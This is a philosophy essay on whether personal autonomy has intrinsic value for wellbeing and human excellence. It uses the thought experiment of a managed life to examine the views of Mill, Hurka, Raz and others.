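# Autonomy as valuable in itself and as part of a good life

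## What it means to value self-direction for its own sake

Autonomy is the directing of one's own life by one's own values and choices. It is useful because people often know better than anyone else what will suit them, so leaving decisions to them tends to work out well. Many philosophers think it is also valuable apart from its usefulness. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) assumes that an autonomous life is, other things being equal, better than one without self-direction. Borrowing a metaphor from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, Enoch describes an autonomous person as part-author of her life story rather than merely its protagonist. She is only part-author because circumstances outside her control also shape her life.

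Whether that assumption is true depends on what "autonomous", "better" and "other things being equal" mean, and philosophers have meant quite different things by each.

### Senses of autonomy

The word "autonomy" joins the Greek stems for "self" and "law", and Greek writers used it almost entirely of cities that governed themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* places the shift to persons in the European Enlightenment, above all in the work of Immanuel Kant. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the other main source of the modern debate, never uses the word. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, draws on the political origin and models the person on a sovereign state. Feinberg points out that people who call someone autonomous may mean any of four things: that she has the capacity to govern herself, which is a matter of degree; that she actually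 governs herself; that she meets an ideal of character built on self-government; or that she has the sovereign authority to govern herself, a right that is absolute within her own domain.

A person can have some of these without the others. A competent woman who has let her brother decide everything since childhood has the capacity and the right to govern herself but barely exercises either. Self-government can also vary across parts of a person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous in general, though some cannot control their smoking. It also distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal independence that most adults have and that guards against unchecked paternalism (overriding people's choices for their own good), from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody fully attains.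 Enoch's claim about better lives concerns the self-government a person actually exercises, which is a matter of degree, and it is clearest to reserve the word "autonomy" for that.

Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, lists four kinds of self-rule, each of which someone may have as a mere capacity or successfully exercise. Personal autonomy is determining one's conduct by the values one cherishes most, as when a violinist turns down a better-paid post abroad because her quartet matters more to her than the money. Moral autonomy is choosing in accord with one's own moral convictions, as when an accountant refuses to sign figures she believes are dishonest. Rational autonomy is acting on what one believes to be the weightiest reasons, as when a patient who dreads the dentist goes anyway because she judges the case for going to be stronger. Agential autonomy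 requires much less, only that the behaviour be a genuine action of the person's own, such as raising a hand to vote, as opposed to an arm jerking in a spasm.

Someone who lights a cigarette against her better judgment has acted, so she has agential autonomy, but she has failed at rational autonomy and probably at personal autonomy too. How far a severe addiction undermines self-government, and why, is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy but disagree about how.

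The debate about the good life is mostly about personal autonomy. *Kant's Conception of Personal Autonomy* quotes Raz, who calls it an ideal of individual wellbeing and warns against confusing it with Kant's idea that morality consists of principles that people enact for themselves. Most writers also distinguish autonomy, which concerns whether the desires a person acts on are her own, from freedom, which concerns whether anything stops her from acting. Someone who faces no obstacles but acts on desires that another person instilled in her may be free and still lack autonomy.

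### Kinds of value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains intrinsic value by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it satisfies their needs, and that is perhaps good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is "it just is", and whatever the person is then describing has, in their view, value for its own sake. Something has instrumental value when it is good only because of what it brings about. If choosing their own careers is good for people only because they pick ones they enjoy, their autonomy has instrumental value. Those who think autonomy is intrinsically valuable would still call it good even if people could get the same enjoyment another way.

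Being good for somebody is also different from being simply good. A villain's health is good for the villain, but it may not be a good thing that the villain is healthy. Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and philosophers call this kind of value prudential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the contrast with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. The claim that autonomy has intrinsic value may therefore mean that it is good in itself for the autonomous person, or that the world is better for containing autonomous lives, whoever benefits.

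If autonomy is good in itself for the autonomous person, it is a constituent of her wellbeing rather than a cause of it, just as playing in tune is part of a good performance, while rehearsal helps to cause one. Darwall illustrates the difference with two utilitarians. For a follower of Jeremy Bentham, only pleasant feeling makes a life go well. Choosing for oneself may be pleasant or lead to pleasure, but its value lies in the pleasure, and an equal pleasure from another source would be worth exactly as much. Mill, as Darwall reads him, holds that personal autonomy is itself a part of happiness. Both want to promote happiness, but they would disagree about how well life is going for a contented person who decides nothing.

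### Theories of wellbeing in outline

Whether autonomy is a constituent of wellbeing depends partly on what wellbeing is. Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) sorted theories of wellbeing into three groups, and this classification has become standard.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so autonomy can be valuable only as a means to it. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences she most valued, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on wellbeing warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at this one case, since a hedonist can accept that people are repelled by the machine and still question whether their reaction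 is good evidence against hedonism.

On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Parfit thinks the unrestricted version, which counts all of a person's desires, is implausible. If I meet a sick stranger on a train, want him to recover, and never hear that he did, his recovery does not improve my life. A more careful version, which Parfit calls the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. He also argues for giving priority to preferences about one's life as a whole. His example is a drug, neither pleasant nor painful, that makes a person wake every morning with a fierce desire for another dose, which is always available. If we simply added up fulfilled desires, we would have to conclude that the addict's life keeps getting better, which is hard to believe. For desire theorists, then, autonomy is good for people who want it. A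 settled wish to run one's own life is a preference about the whole of it, so it may count for a great deal on Parfit's preferred version.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the good things might include knowledge, rational activity and the development of one's abilities, and that the bad things might include being manipulated, deceived or deprived of liberty. Some philosophers put autonomy itself on the list. Critics call such lists élitist because they count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Hybrid theorists respond that a person benefits only when they have both a good thing and the right attitude towards it.

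Perfectionists explain what belongs on the list by arguing that some activities and capacities are good for human beings because they develop human nature. The view goes back to Aristotle, and Thomas Hurka is a leading modern defender. If deciding how to live is among the things that human beings characteristically do, autonomy has a strong claim to be on the list. A sceptic can reply that being an excellent human being is different from having a life that is good for oneself, so a person could lose some excellence without being worse off.

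No theory of wellbeing by itself justifies interfering in someone's life. A person can believe that a neighbour's life would go better with less television and more Shakespeare and still believe that nobody may force her to live that way.

### Mara's managed life

Suppose a manager chooses Mara's career, home and partner, and chooses better than she would have. As a result, Mara is healthier and richer, enjoys her days more, and has a warmer marriage and warmer friendships. A managed life, like Mara's, is one in which someone or something else makes the person's main decisions. For now, it does not matter whether the manager is a parent, an official or a machine. It does matter how the manager got the job and what Mara knows about it, so the case has four variants that differ in these respects.

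In the imposed variant, she knows that the manager's decisions bind her, and she cannot refuse. Coercion and the removal of options are two of Enoch's clearest examples of damage to autonomy. An employee who stays because of threats, or because the employer has made sure no other job is available, has not decided to stay in the way a free colleague has.

In the hidden variant, Mara believes that she is choosing. The manager decides which vacancies she hears about and whom she sits next to at dinner, and she acts on these arrangements without knowing about them. Nobody threatens her, and her life feels just like one she directs herself, so this variant is a good test of theories of well-being. If only the introspectible features of a life count, as some hedonists hold, the deception does not harm her unless she finds out. On Parfit's Success Theory, it is bad for her if she wants not to be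 deceived, even if she never learns the truth.

In the delegated variant, Mara appoints the manager and can end the arrangement whenever she likes. This fits well with Feinberg's political model, in which a sovereign state that grants home rule to a region keeps its ultimate authority and may take the powers back. Mara likewise keeps her full right to govern herself. It is less clear whether she still exercises autonomy. She exercised it when she appointed the manager, and perhaps does so again each time she considers ending the arrangement and decides not to, but in between someone else decides how she lives. Theorists disagree about similar cases. Some deny that a person is autonomous while others severely restrict her choices, however freely she accepted the restrictions. Their opponents reply that this reserves the word "autonomous" for ways of life the theorist happens to approve of.

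In the advised variant the manager only recommends, and Mara weighs each recommendation and may reject it. Suppose she accepts nearly all of them and ends up in much the same career, home and marriage. Darwall recalls Thomas Hobbes's distinction between command and counsel. A command makes a claim on what a person does, and counsel only on what she believes about her reasons. Enoch likewise thinks someone chooses autonomously when she consults experts about a pension and then makes up her own mind, partly based on what they tell her. That following advice is Mara's own decision is not enough to make her autonomous here, because appointing the manager was her own decision too. If the advised variant leaves her more autonomy than the delegated one, it must be because she weighs the recommendations herself, and the difference fades if she drifts into accepting them all unread.

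### What "better outcomes" leaves open

The description of Mara's case says that the manager's choices turn out better, and much of the debate depends on how one takes this. Let A stand for whatever her autonomy contributes to her wellbeing in its own right, which may be nothing, and R for what everything else contributes, so that her total wellbeing is A + R. (Simple addition is a convenience. On some theories the other goods count for less unless she chose or endorses them, and then nobody can fix R without first looking at A.)

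If "better outcomes" means a higher total, the managed life cannot go worse for Mara, because the total already includes any loss of autonomy and other gains are stipulated to outweigh it. Defenders and critics of autonomy should agree on this, since it is true by definition. But it does not follow that the manager has treated her well. Darwall imagines parents who give full weight to their grown daughter's autonomy when they assess her welfare, conclude that she would still be better off if they badgered her into eating broccoli, and yet fail to respect her.

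The interesting reading is that R is higher, where R is the value of everything in Mara's life except autonomy, including her health, income, enjoyment and relationships. Let A be the value of her autonomy in itself. Suppose that, left to herself, Mara would have had an R of 60 and an A of 20, for a total of 80. A manager who raises R to 70 but reduces A to zero leaves her worse off, with a total of 70, although every other part of her life has improved. A more skilled manager who raises R to 90 leaves her better off overall, but she has still lost the 20. If autonomy is worth nothing in itself, A was zero all along and both managers have simply made her better off. Whether Mara loses anything is therefore a separate question from whether she ends up worse off overall.

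This reading resembles the philosopher G. E. Moore's test for intrinsic value, in which we consider a thing by itself and ask whether its existence would be good. Mara's case cannot isolate autonomy completely, but it removes the usual reasons for wanting it. Suppose she would have enjoyed choosing her own house. That enjoyment belongs to R, and the managed life contains more enjoyment in total, so nobody can point to it as what she has lost.

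The stipulation is hard to keep in mind, since real managers make mistakes and abuse their position, and unease about them may affect judgments about an imaginary manager who does neither. Nudges are non-coercive changes to the setting of a choice that steer people towards one option. Enoch reports that many people remain uncomfortable with nudges even when they assume away abuse and error. This is some evidence that the discomfort has another source, but it is only as good as people's ability to assume such things away. The stipulation may also be impossible to satisfy in full. If a marriage is good partly because both partners chose it, no manager can give Mara a marriage that is better in every way.

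Even if everything apart from autonomy is better, there are four possible answers to what, if anything, is bad about Mara's situation. She may have lost something herself, because autonomy is part of her wellbeing or because other goods benefit her less without it. Her life may have less excellence, showing less of what is admirable in a human being, whether or not it is worse for her. Someone may have wronged her by making decisions that were hers to make, even if she benefited overall. Or nothing is missing, because autonomy was only a means to things the manager has fully supplied. The four variants help to separate these answers. If the problem is that she was wronged, it should largely disappear once she freely appoints the manager and can dismiss the manager at will. If the problem is that she no longer works out for herself how to live, appointing someone else to do it will not help,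 and only the variant in which she weighs the advice lets her do so again.

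## Autonomy as a human excellence: Mill and Hurka

One possible complaint about Mara's managed life is that it shows less of what is admirable in a human being. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of this complaint in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being". Mill uses "individuality" to mean living by one's own plan, from one's own desires and judgments, and he equates it with developing one's powers. He borrowed the ideal from Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman, who thought that people should develop all their powers into a consistent whole and that this requires both freedom and a variety of situations.

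### Mill on choosing

In this chapter, Mill argues against deferring to custom. He thinks the young should learn what earlier generations found out, but that an adult should interpret that experience for herself. The people who formed a custom may have had too narrow an experience or misread it, or their conclusions may be right only for people unlike her. Even if the custom is good and suits her, following it merely because it is the custom develops nothing in her that is distinctively human. A manager who always knows what suits Mara would remove the worries about error and bad fit, but not the complaint that she develops nothing.

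According to Mill, people exercise perception, judgment, discriminating feeling and even moral preference only in making a choice. A teacher deciding whether to retrain as a vet, for example, has to observe what vets do, reason about how the change would turn out, gather facts about fees and hours, and tell a lasting interest from a passing one. Once she has decided, she needs firmness and self-control to finish the course. Someone who lets others choose her plan of life needs only the ability to imitate. Mill adds that people use these qualities in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves.

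He also compares the mental powers to muscles, which grow stronger only with use. On this comparison, choosing is valuable because it strengthens those powers, but a managed person could strengthen them in other ways. If the manager makes Mara a surgeon, she will use perception, judgment and self-control all day. Jukka Varelius goes further in *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others*, pointing out that using one's reason is a mental activity that requires no real options, so even slaves can do it. Mill's claim that we use these powers only when we choose is therefore too strong. He can still make the narrower claim that someone who never decides how to live never uses her judgment on that subject.

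On Mill's argument, the hidden variant of Mara's case unexpectedly ranks above the delegated one. In the hidden variant she still compares vacancies, thinks ahead and decides, so she uses most of the faculties on Mill's list, even though the manager has picked what she sees. In the delegated variant she has agreed to everything but uses hardly any of those faculties. Anyone who finds the hidden variant worse must be objecting to something other than unused faculties, such as the deception.

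Mill tests his view on two imaginary cases. He admits that a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without using any of these faculties, but asks, "But what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" He expects the reader to answer that it will be lower. This is close to Mara's case, because Mill grants that the guidance works. But a reader could agree that the man's worth as a human being is lower and still think him as well off as anyone.

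Mill then imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for these automatons, even the people of his own day, whom he considers starved specimens of what human nature can produce. Since the work would still get done, the loss must lie in the people themselves. This argument is convincing, but it does little to show that choosing itself is valuable. The automatons presumably feel nothing, so a hedonist would also regret the exchange, as would anyone who values love or knowledge. The guided man is a better test because he is a conscious person who lacks only the use of his own judgment.

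### Mill's hedonism

In *Utilitarianism* (1861) Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. If only pleasure is good in itself, individuality should be valuable only as a means to it, and a person guided by others loses nothing so long as he enjoys himself as much as other people do. Yet in *On Liberty* Mill calls individuality an ingredient of happiness and complains that most people see no "intrinsic worth" in spontaneity. Readers have disagreed about how to reconcile these statements.

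One solution is to read Mill loosely, so that he calls individuality an ingredient of happiness because it so reliably causes happiness. The later pages of the chapter fit this reading, since there Mill tries to persuade people who do not want liberty that they will benefit from the discoveries and new practices of those who do. But he adds those pages for readers unconvinced by the case for human development, so they are poor evidence that he thought that case rested on such benefits.

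Darwall suggests instead that Mill saw autonomy as part of a distinctive kind of pleasure. Mill held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people have a sense of dignity that makes them unwilling to sink to a lower kind of existence. On this reading, the guided man misses a pleasure that only self-directing people can have, and more comfort may not make up for it. But it is hard to say what makes this pleasure higher. If it is only how the pleasure feels, a manager who secretly arranged for Mara to have the same feeling would deprive her of nothing. If it is the activity she takes pleasure in, then the activity adds value of its own, and many critics would say that Mill has abandoned hedonism.

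Other readers conclude that Mill did abandon hedonism, at least in *On Liberty*, where he appeals to the interests of human beings as progressive beings. This reading best fits the passage about the guided man, but it makes Mill's position inconsistent with his own definition of happiness. For the value of autonomy, what Mill believed matters less than what his example requires. If the guided man's pleasures match anyone else's in every respect, a hedonist has no reason to think him worse off. A reader who still thinks he lacks something needs a different theory of value.

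### Perfectionism with and without human nature

Perfectionists can accept Mill's verdict directly, since they hold that contentment alone does not make a life good. Hurka's encyclopedia entry *Perfectionism* (2021) distinguishes a broad sense of the term from a narrow one. Perfectionists in the broad sense simply list the goods, which have historically included knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals. Perfectionists in the narrow sense also trace every good to capacities fundamental to human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) calls the two versions objective goods perfectionism and human nature perfectionism.

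On the human nature version, autonomy is valuable because it is one of the most important uses of reason, so it has value only as far as it develops reason. Someone who changes careers every year on a whim may run her own life without developing her reason much.

On the list version, autonomy can be one of the goods, which is how Steven Wall treats it in *Autonomy and Options*. Wall thinks autonomy may benefit a person more if she values it, but that it benefits her even if she does not. He also thinks autonomy lies in how people pursue other things. A cellist aims to play well, and she is autonomous because she took up music and continues with it on her own terms. Autonomy can also be part of other goods on the list, since many of them, such as making a friend or mastering a subject, require self-direction and cannot be achieved on another person's behalf.

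One objection to perfectionism is that it leaves people little to decide, because if there is a best way to be human, a wise manager could work it out and assign it. Perfectionists reply that people with different temperaments and talents develop best through different activities, so one person should paint and another should train as an athlete. But a manager who learned enough about Mara could still assign her the right activity. The case for her own choice is better if some goods are incomparable, so that neither of two lives is better than the other and they are not exactly equal either. A life rich in friendship and a life rich in understanding may be incomparable in this way. Wall takes from Robert Nozick the idea of "creative pluralism", on which there is no single correct ranking of the objective goods and no best mixture of them. Even a manager who knew everything about Mara and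 about value would then have no correct mixture to assign her, and her choice of mixture would show her individuality.

### Hurka's argument from rejected options

None of this explains why choosing an activity should make a life better than doing the same activity without a choice. Hurka proposed an explanation in "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987) and developed it in *Perfectionism* (1993). In the book he takes from Aristotle the idea that human nature includes practical rationality, which people exercise by forming intentions and making them come true. A person who intentionally determines more about the world, and more that matters, exercises this capacity more fully.

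Suppose Ines can enter any of ten careers and becomes a nurse. Ruth is a nurse too, but officials assigned her to nursing and closed the other nine careers to her. The two women do the same work equally well, and each makes it true that she is a nurse. Ines also makes it true that she is not a lawyer, a farmer, or any of the other things she could have become. Ruth is not a lawyer either, but the officials are responsible for that. So Ines is responsible for ten facts about her working life, and Ruth for only one. Ines has therefore exercised more agency, and if agency is a human excellence, her life is to that extent more excellent.

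The argument would apply even if Ruth's life were otherwise as good as Ines's, because it does not depend on Ines having chosen better than the officials would have, or on her having enjoyed choosing. A defender of autonomy's intrinsic value needs an argument like this.

A critic may suspect double counting. Nobody can pursue all ten careers, so Ines's being a nurse already implies that she is not a lawyer, and the nine extra facts seem to add nothing. Hurka can answer that responsibility does not depend on which facts follow from which. Ines would have been a lawyer if she had decided differently, while no decision of Ruth's would have made her one. A harder objection is that being responsible for more facts may not be worth anything. A man who carefully places a thousand pebbles in a row is responsible for a thousand facts about where they lie, but he seems to have achieved little.

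### Which rejected options count

If Ines's nine alternatives were posts on the same ward that differed from hers only in the colour of the uniform, she would still turn down nine options, but she would have scarcely more control over her life than Ruth has. Joseph Raz makes a similar point with a man who has fallen into a pit and can choose only among trivial things. Counting rejected options gives the wrong result in such cases. Hurka's theory can correct it, because he ranks a person's aims by how far they extend and how much else they organise. Turning down law then counts for more than turning down a blue uniform, because it settles what Ines will do for forty years and not just what she will wear. But this means that much of the value that seemed to come from the number of options comes from their importance instead.

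Even important options may add nothing if they are plainly worse than another one on offer. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen, who doubts that a buyer gains anything when a dealer adds a second car just like the first except for a defective gearbox. Gustafsson uses this idea in a proof that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. Let b be buying insurance, s going without it, and f getting the same insurance free. A rational person may prefer b to s or s to b, but she must prefer f to both. If freedom of choice is good in itself, Gustafsson argues, its value should meet these conditions:

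- A choice between b and s is worth more than having b forced on one, because rational people could decide it either way.
- Adding options that are plainly worse than one already available adds no value, so a choice among b, s and f is worth no more than f alone.
- Adding options never reduces the value, so a choice among b, s and f is worth at least as much as a choice between b and s.
- No situation with a single option offers more valuable freedom than another, because neither offers any choice.
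- If one situation is at least as good in this respect as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

The conditions contradict one another. Having f alone is worth at least as much as choosing among all three. Choosing among all three is worth at least as much as choosing between b and s, which is worth more than having b alone. So f alone offers more valuable freedom than b alone, although neither offers any choice.

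Gustafsson discusses the value of having options, and Hurka the value of what people do with them, but Hurka faces much the same difficulty. If turning down a plainly worse option counts for something, he has to accept that the car with the bad gearbox adds a little excellence to the buyer's life. If it counts for nothing, an offer of free insurance leaves a person with less to decide, so adding an option reduces the value of her choice. The second answer seems more plausible, since people exercise less judgment when the right choice is obvious. It also means that a manager could reduce Mara's autonomy without taking anything away, by adding an offer so good that nobody would refuse it.

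Options that a person never considered raise a different difficulty. Suppose that all ten careers were open to Ines but she had heard of only three. She could have become a cartographer, but she never rejected cartography. On Hurka's account, agency consists in carrying out intentions, so of the careers she did not choose, only the two she considered and turned down should count toward her agency. A long list of openings therefore does little for people who know nothing about them. By deciding which vacancies Mara hears about, the hidden manager likewise takes away her chance to reject some careers, though nobody has closed any of them to her.

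Wall describes the reverse mistake, in which someone weighs several options and picks the one she thinks best, but the others were never available. On learning this, she would feel that her choice had lacked something important. By Hurka's argument, it lacked something because going without the other options was not her doing. She meant to reject them, but they were closed to her whatever she decided. A rejection therefore counts only if the option is both open to the person and known to her.

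A person with only one option has nothing to reject. Ruth is still an agent in her work, because she forms plans for each patient and carries them out, but the choice of career adds nothing to her agency. If she could refuse the job and live on her savings, she would have two options and would reject one of them by working. Gustafsson reports another of Sen's examples, in which two people are starving. One has no food, and the other could eat but abstains for religious reasons. They are equally hungry, but only the one who fasts has made it true that she goes without food.

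Wall gives two reasons not to conclude from this argument that people should have as many options as possible. People direct their lives partly by making binding commitments, such as marriage, which close off later choices. Some options are also so enticing that they draw people away from plans they care about. Hurka can accept both points. Getting married is itself a large decision to reject other ways of living, and someone who gives in to a temptation she had resolved to resist has failed to carry out her own intention.

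### Objections to the perfectionist case

The human nature version depends on an account of human nature, and Dale Dorsey doubts that any account can both explain why things are good and give plausible results. Human beings characteristically reason, but they also characteristically deceive one another and fight wars. Hurka counts only properties that are essential to human beings and that they have as living things, rather than everything they characteristically do. This excludes trivial properties such as taking up space. A critic can still ask why developing an essential property should be good. And if the perfectionist picks out the essential properties by checking which ones produce an attractive list of goods, the perfectionist is using the list to support a theory of human nature that was supposed to justify it.

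A perfectionist may reply that every moral theory adjusts its principles and its judgments about cases to fit each other. She may also avoid the objection by keeping the list but no longer appealing to human nature. She then needs another explanation of why autonomy is on the list and, say, physical height is not. Hurka's argument from rejected options could succeed even if the human nature version fails. It requires only that agency is valuable, which someone could accept without any theory of what is essential to human beings.

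Another objection concerns how much autonomy is worth. Suppose the manager moves Mara from an office job she chose into physics, where she makes an important discovery. She loses some autonomy but gains knowledge and achievement. Hurka has no obvious reason to think her life less excellent overall, because on his account autonomy is one way of exercising agency and a difficult research project is another. His summary of his 2011 book *The Best Things in Life* lists pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and personal love, but does not name autonomy.

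A defender of autonomy can reply with Wall's point that autonomy lies in how people pursue other goods. Knowledge and friendship compete for a person's time, but she can be autonomous in pursuing either, so autonomy can add value in every part of her life at once. A manager who takes over all her main decisions removes that value everywhere. This doesn't establish how much value is lost, and perfectionists have no agreed scale for comparing it with the value of a discovery in physics. Wall thinks it implausible that autonomy is the only objective good, so he too must allow that other goods can sometimes outweigh it.

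If they can, perfectionism permits some paternalism, which alarms many liberals. Mill would let society restrain an adult only to protect other people. Hurka's argument supports a weaker rule. Suppose officials close the worst of Ines's ten careers for her own good. She now turns down eight careers instead of nine. That loss is real but small, and it could be worth accepting if the closed career would have ruined her life. Subsidies for good careers would leave all ten open. As *Neutralizing Perfection* (1999) notes, Hurka defends state perfectionism, the view that governments may promote good ways of living, and he doubts that an activity must lose all its value because someone was pushed into it.

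Hurka replies that perfectionists who count autonomy among the goods always have a reason to favour liberty, since every restriction takes away something of value. Officials also face a practical limit, because they can make a man attend concerts but cannot make him appreciate the music. Raz thinks autonomy has value only in the pursuit of worthwhile things, so he would see less loss in some restrictions. On Hurka's account, though, Ines exercises agency even in turning down a bad career, so closing that option always takes something from her. Neither view forbids paternalism outright, so a liberal who wants a complete ban will have to argue for it on other grounds, such as people's right to decide for themselves.

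### Excellence and wellbeing

Even if Mara's life has less excellence, it may be no worse for her. A doctor who ruins her health in an epidemic may have an excellent life that goes badly for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article therefore defines perfectionism by excellence, which it treats as a broader notion than wellbeing. Mill moves between the two ideas without comment. His chapter title is about wellbeing, but he asks about the guided man's worth. He says that people who develop their individuality become more valuable to themselves as well as to others, but he gives no separate argument for this.

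Hurka would reject the contrast. In "Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being,' for 'Simply Good'" (2021), he argues that ethics should drop the idea of what is good for a person and use only the idea of what is good. If he is right, once we have said that Mara's life contains less good, there is no further question about whether she is worse off. This avoids the problem, but it makes it harder to explain why her autonomy should matter especially to her. If the aim is only that human nature should flourish, she seems to have no more reason to care about her own development than about a stranger's.

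It also gives her little protection from other people. Darwall observes that if autonomy is simply a good outcome, everyone has the same reason to promote it, no matter whose autonomy it is. Suppose that interfering with one person would shock someone else into leaving a third person alone. One person would suffer interference either way, so the value of autonomy would give no reason to prefer either course. If the shock would save two people from interference, the value of autonomy would count in favour of interfering with the first.

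Other philosophers keep the idea of wellbeing and treat perfectionism as a theory of it. *Prudential Perfectionism* starts by assuming that perfectionism is about what is good for a person, while acknowledging that philosophers disagree even on that. Philosophers who take this view need some reason to believe that an excellence benefits the person who has it, and Darwall's account of welfare suggests how to look for one. He holds that a person's good is what it would be rational to want for her, for her own sake, if one cared about her. Suppose parents could choose between two futures in which their daughter would be equally contented. In one she would run her own life, and in the other someone would always have to lead her. Most parents would probably choose the first, and they would say that they chose it for her sake.

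The sceptic can reasonably reply that parents want their daughter to be able to manage without a guide because they know guides can die, make mistakes or turn cruel. That is a reason to value her ability to run her own life as insurance, but it doesn't show whether using the ability benefits her. The parents' preference would answer the sceptic only if they were certain that the guidance would never fail and still wanted her to decide for herself. They would also have to want this for her sake, not because it would make them prouder of her.

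## Autonomy that has value only among worthwhile options

In his influential book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that autonomy makes a life better only when a person uses it to pursue something worthwhile. Unlike Hurka, he sees no value in having bad careers to turn down.

### Raz's three conditions

Raz's part authors have some control over their destiny, "fashioning it through successive decisions throughout their lives" (quoted in Stoljar 2017, *Relational Autonomy and Perfectionism*). A single large decision at the age of twenty would not be enough. Raz thinks such a life has three conditions: certain mental abilities, such as being able to form plans and carry them out; an adequate range of options; and independence from coercion and manipulation. Two people with the same abilities and outlook can therefore differ in autonomy because of their surroundings.

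Raz illustrates the need for options with two cases. A man trapped in a pit has enough food and water to stay alive, but he can decide little besides when to sleep and when to move about. A woman shares a desert island with a carnivorous animal that hunts her. Her decisions matter, since a wrong one could kill her, but staying alive takes all her attention. As Stoljar explains, both lack adequate options. The man's options are trivial, and the woman's lack variety because everything she does has to serve her survival.

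Both of them could still meet the other two conditions, since both may think clearly and no other person controls either of them. Wall stipulates that the man is in the pit only through bad luck, to show that a sound mind and freedom from interference are not enough for autonomy.

Raz also proposes a general test. A person's options are adequate if they let her keep up, throughout her life, activities that together exercise all the capacities human beings have an innate drive to use, and let her decline to develop any of them. These include drives to move about, stimulate the senses, engage the imagination and the affections, and occupy the mind. The man in the pit has nobody to be fond of and little to occupy his mind. The hunted woman uses her body, senses and wits to the full, but her options fail the second half of the test because she cannot safely neglect any of these capacities.

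Independence is a separate condition because a person can have plenty of options and still be under someone's control. In the hidden variant of Mara's managed life, she has a sound mind and many vacancies to choose from, but the manager steers her. It is harder to explain why control by another person should be worse for her autonomy than an equal loss of options through bad luck. *Autonomy and Options* discusses a stranger who tells a driver that her car is likely to be damaged if she parks in a certain spot. She takes this for a threat, then learns that it was a friendly warning about building work overhead, but she loses the same parking space in either case.

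Wall answers that an unjustified threat closes one option and also spoils the others, because the person now pursues them while subject to someone's interference. How much this matters depends on the person's relationship with whoever makes the threat, so it matters very little with a stranger but a great deal with an employer or a spouse. Wall thinks it hardly matters for most citizens of large modern states when the government wrongly restricts them, since their dealings with it are impersonal. Mara's manager is involved in her work, her home and her marriage, so on this view the manager's control would be much worse for her than the same restrictions arising by accident.

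### The argument that autonomy needs the good

Raz's claim that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good rests on a view about why people have goals at all. The argument has four steps:

1. People pursue a goal because they believe there is something good about it.
2. If there is nothing good about it, achieving it does not benefit them, because they wanted it only under a false description.
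3. Autonomy matters because it enables people to have good lives, and they exercise it in pursuing their goals rather than as a separate activity.
4. So if a pursuit adds nothing to a person's life, directing that pursuit herself adds nothing either.

Raz's example is a man who counts pebbles on a beach. Raz thinks the man must believe this is worth doing, and since he is wrong, doing it is not in his interests. Wall largely agrees but points out that the man may simply want to count pebbles, without thinking he has any reason to. Perhaps people benefit a little from getting what they want. This is an exception to the first two steps, but it doesn't help a defender of autonomy, because the benefit would come from satisfying a desire, not from directing his own life.

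The fourth step is the most doubtful. Even if counting pebbles is worthless, it may still be good for the man that he decided for himself how to spend his time. The value of doing something in a certain way seems to depend on the value of the activity in some cases but not in others. Punctuality is a good quality in a nurse but adds nothing good to a burglary, whereas brisk walking is as healthy for a burglar on the way to a break-in as for anyone else. Raz's argument works only if autonomy is like punctuality, but someone who agrees with Mill that using one's judgment is an excellence in itself will think it is more like walking.

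Raz's claim is also consistent with the idea that autonomy is good for its own sake, and *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* attributes both views to him. Something can have intrinsic value even if it has that value only under certain conditions. Being pleased at a friend's success may be good in itself, but only if the friend has actually succeeded. Similarly, autonomy may be part of a good life, not just a means to one, but only when the person is doing something worthwhile.

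Colburn (2010), in *Anti-Perfectionisms and Autonomy*, thinks the pebble counter is autonomous but gets no benefit from running his own life. On this reading, autonomy for Raz is centrally a matter of deciding for oneself what is valuable, and the demand for valuable options belongs to Raz's theory of wellbeing. Stoljar instead takes Raz to hold that people can lead autonomous lives only if they can choose among a variety of objective goods. If someone's options are all worthless but she believes they are good, Stoljar's reading implies that she is not autonomous, while Colburn's implies that she may be autonomous without benefiting from it. Colburn's reading makes Raz's claim easier to state, because the claim is about when autonomy has value and so assumes that people can have autonomy that lacks value.

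### A worthless life, freely chosen

Suppose Dennis and Carl both spend forty years defrauding pensioners. Dennis chose fraud over several decent careers, while Carl's family forced him into it and he never had another option. Their lives are equally good apart from autonomy. If autonomy is good whatever a person does with it, Dennis has the better life. If autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good, Dennis's autonomy may add nothing, leaving the two lives equally good, or it may make his life worse because the fraud is more fully his own. Raz holds that autonomously choosing the bad makes a life worse than a comparable life without autonomy.

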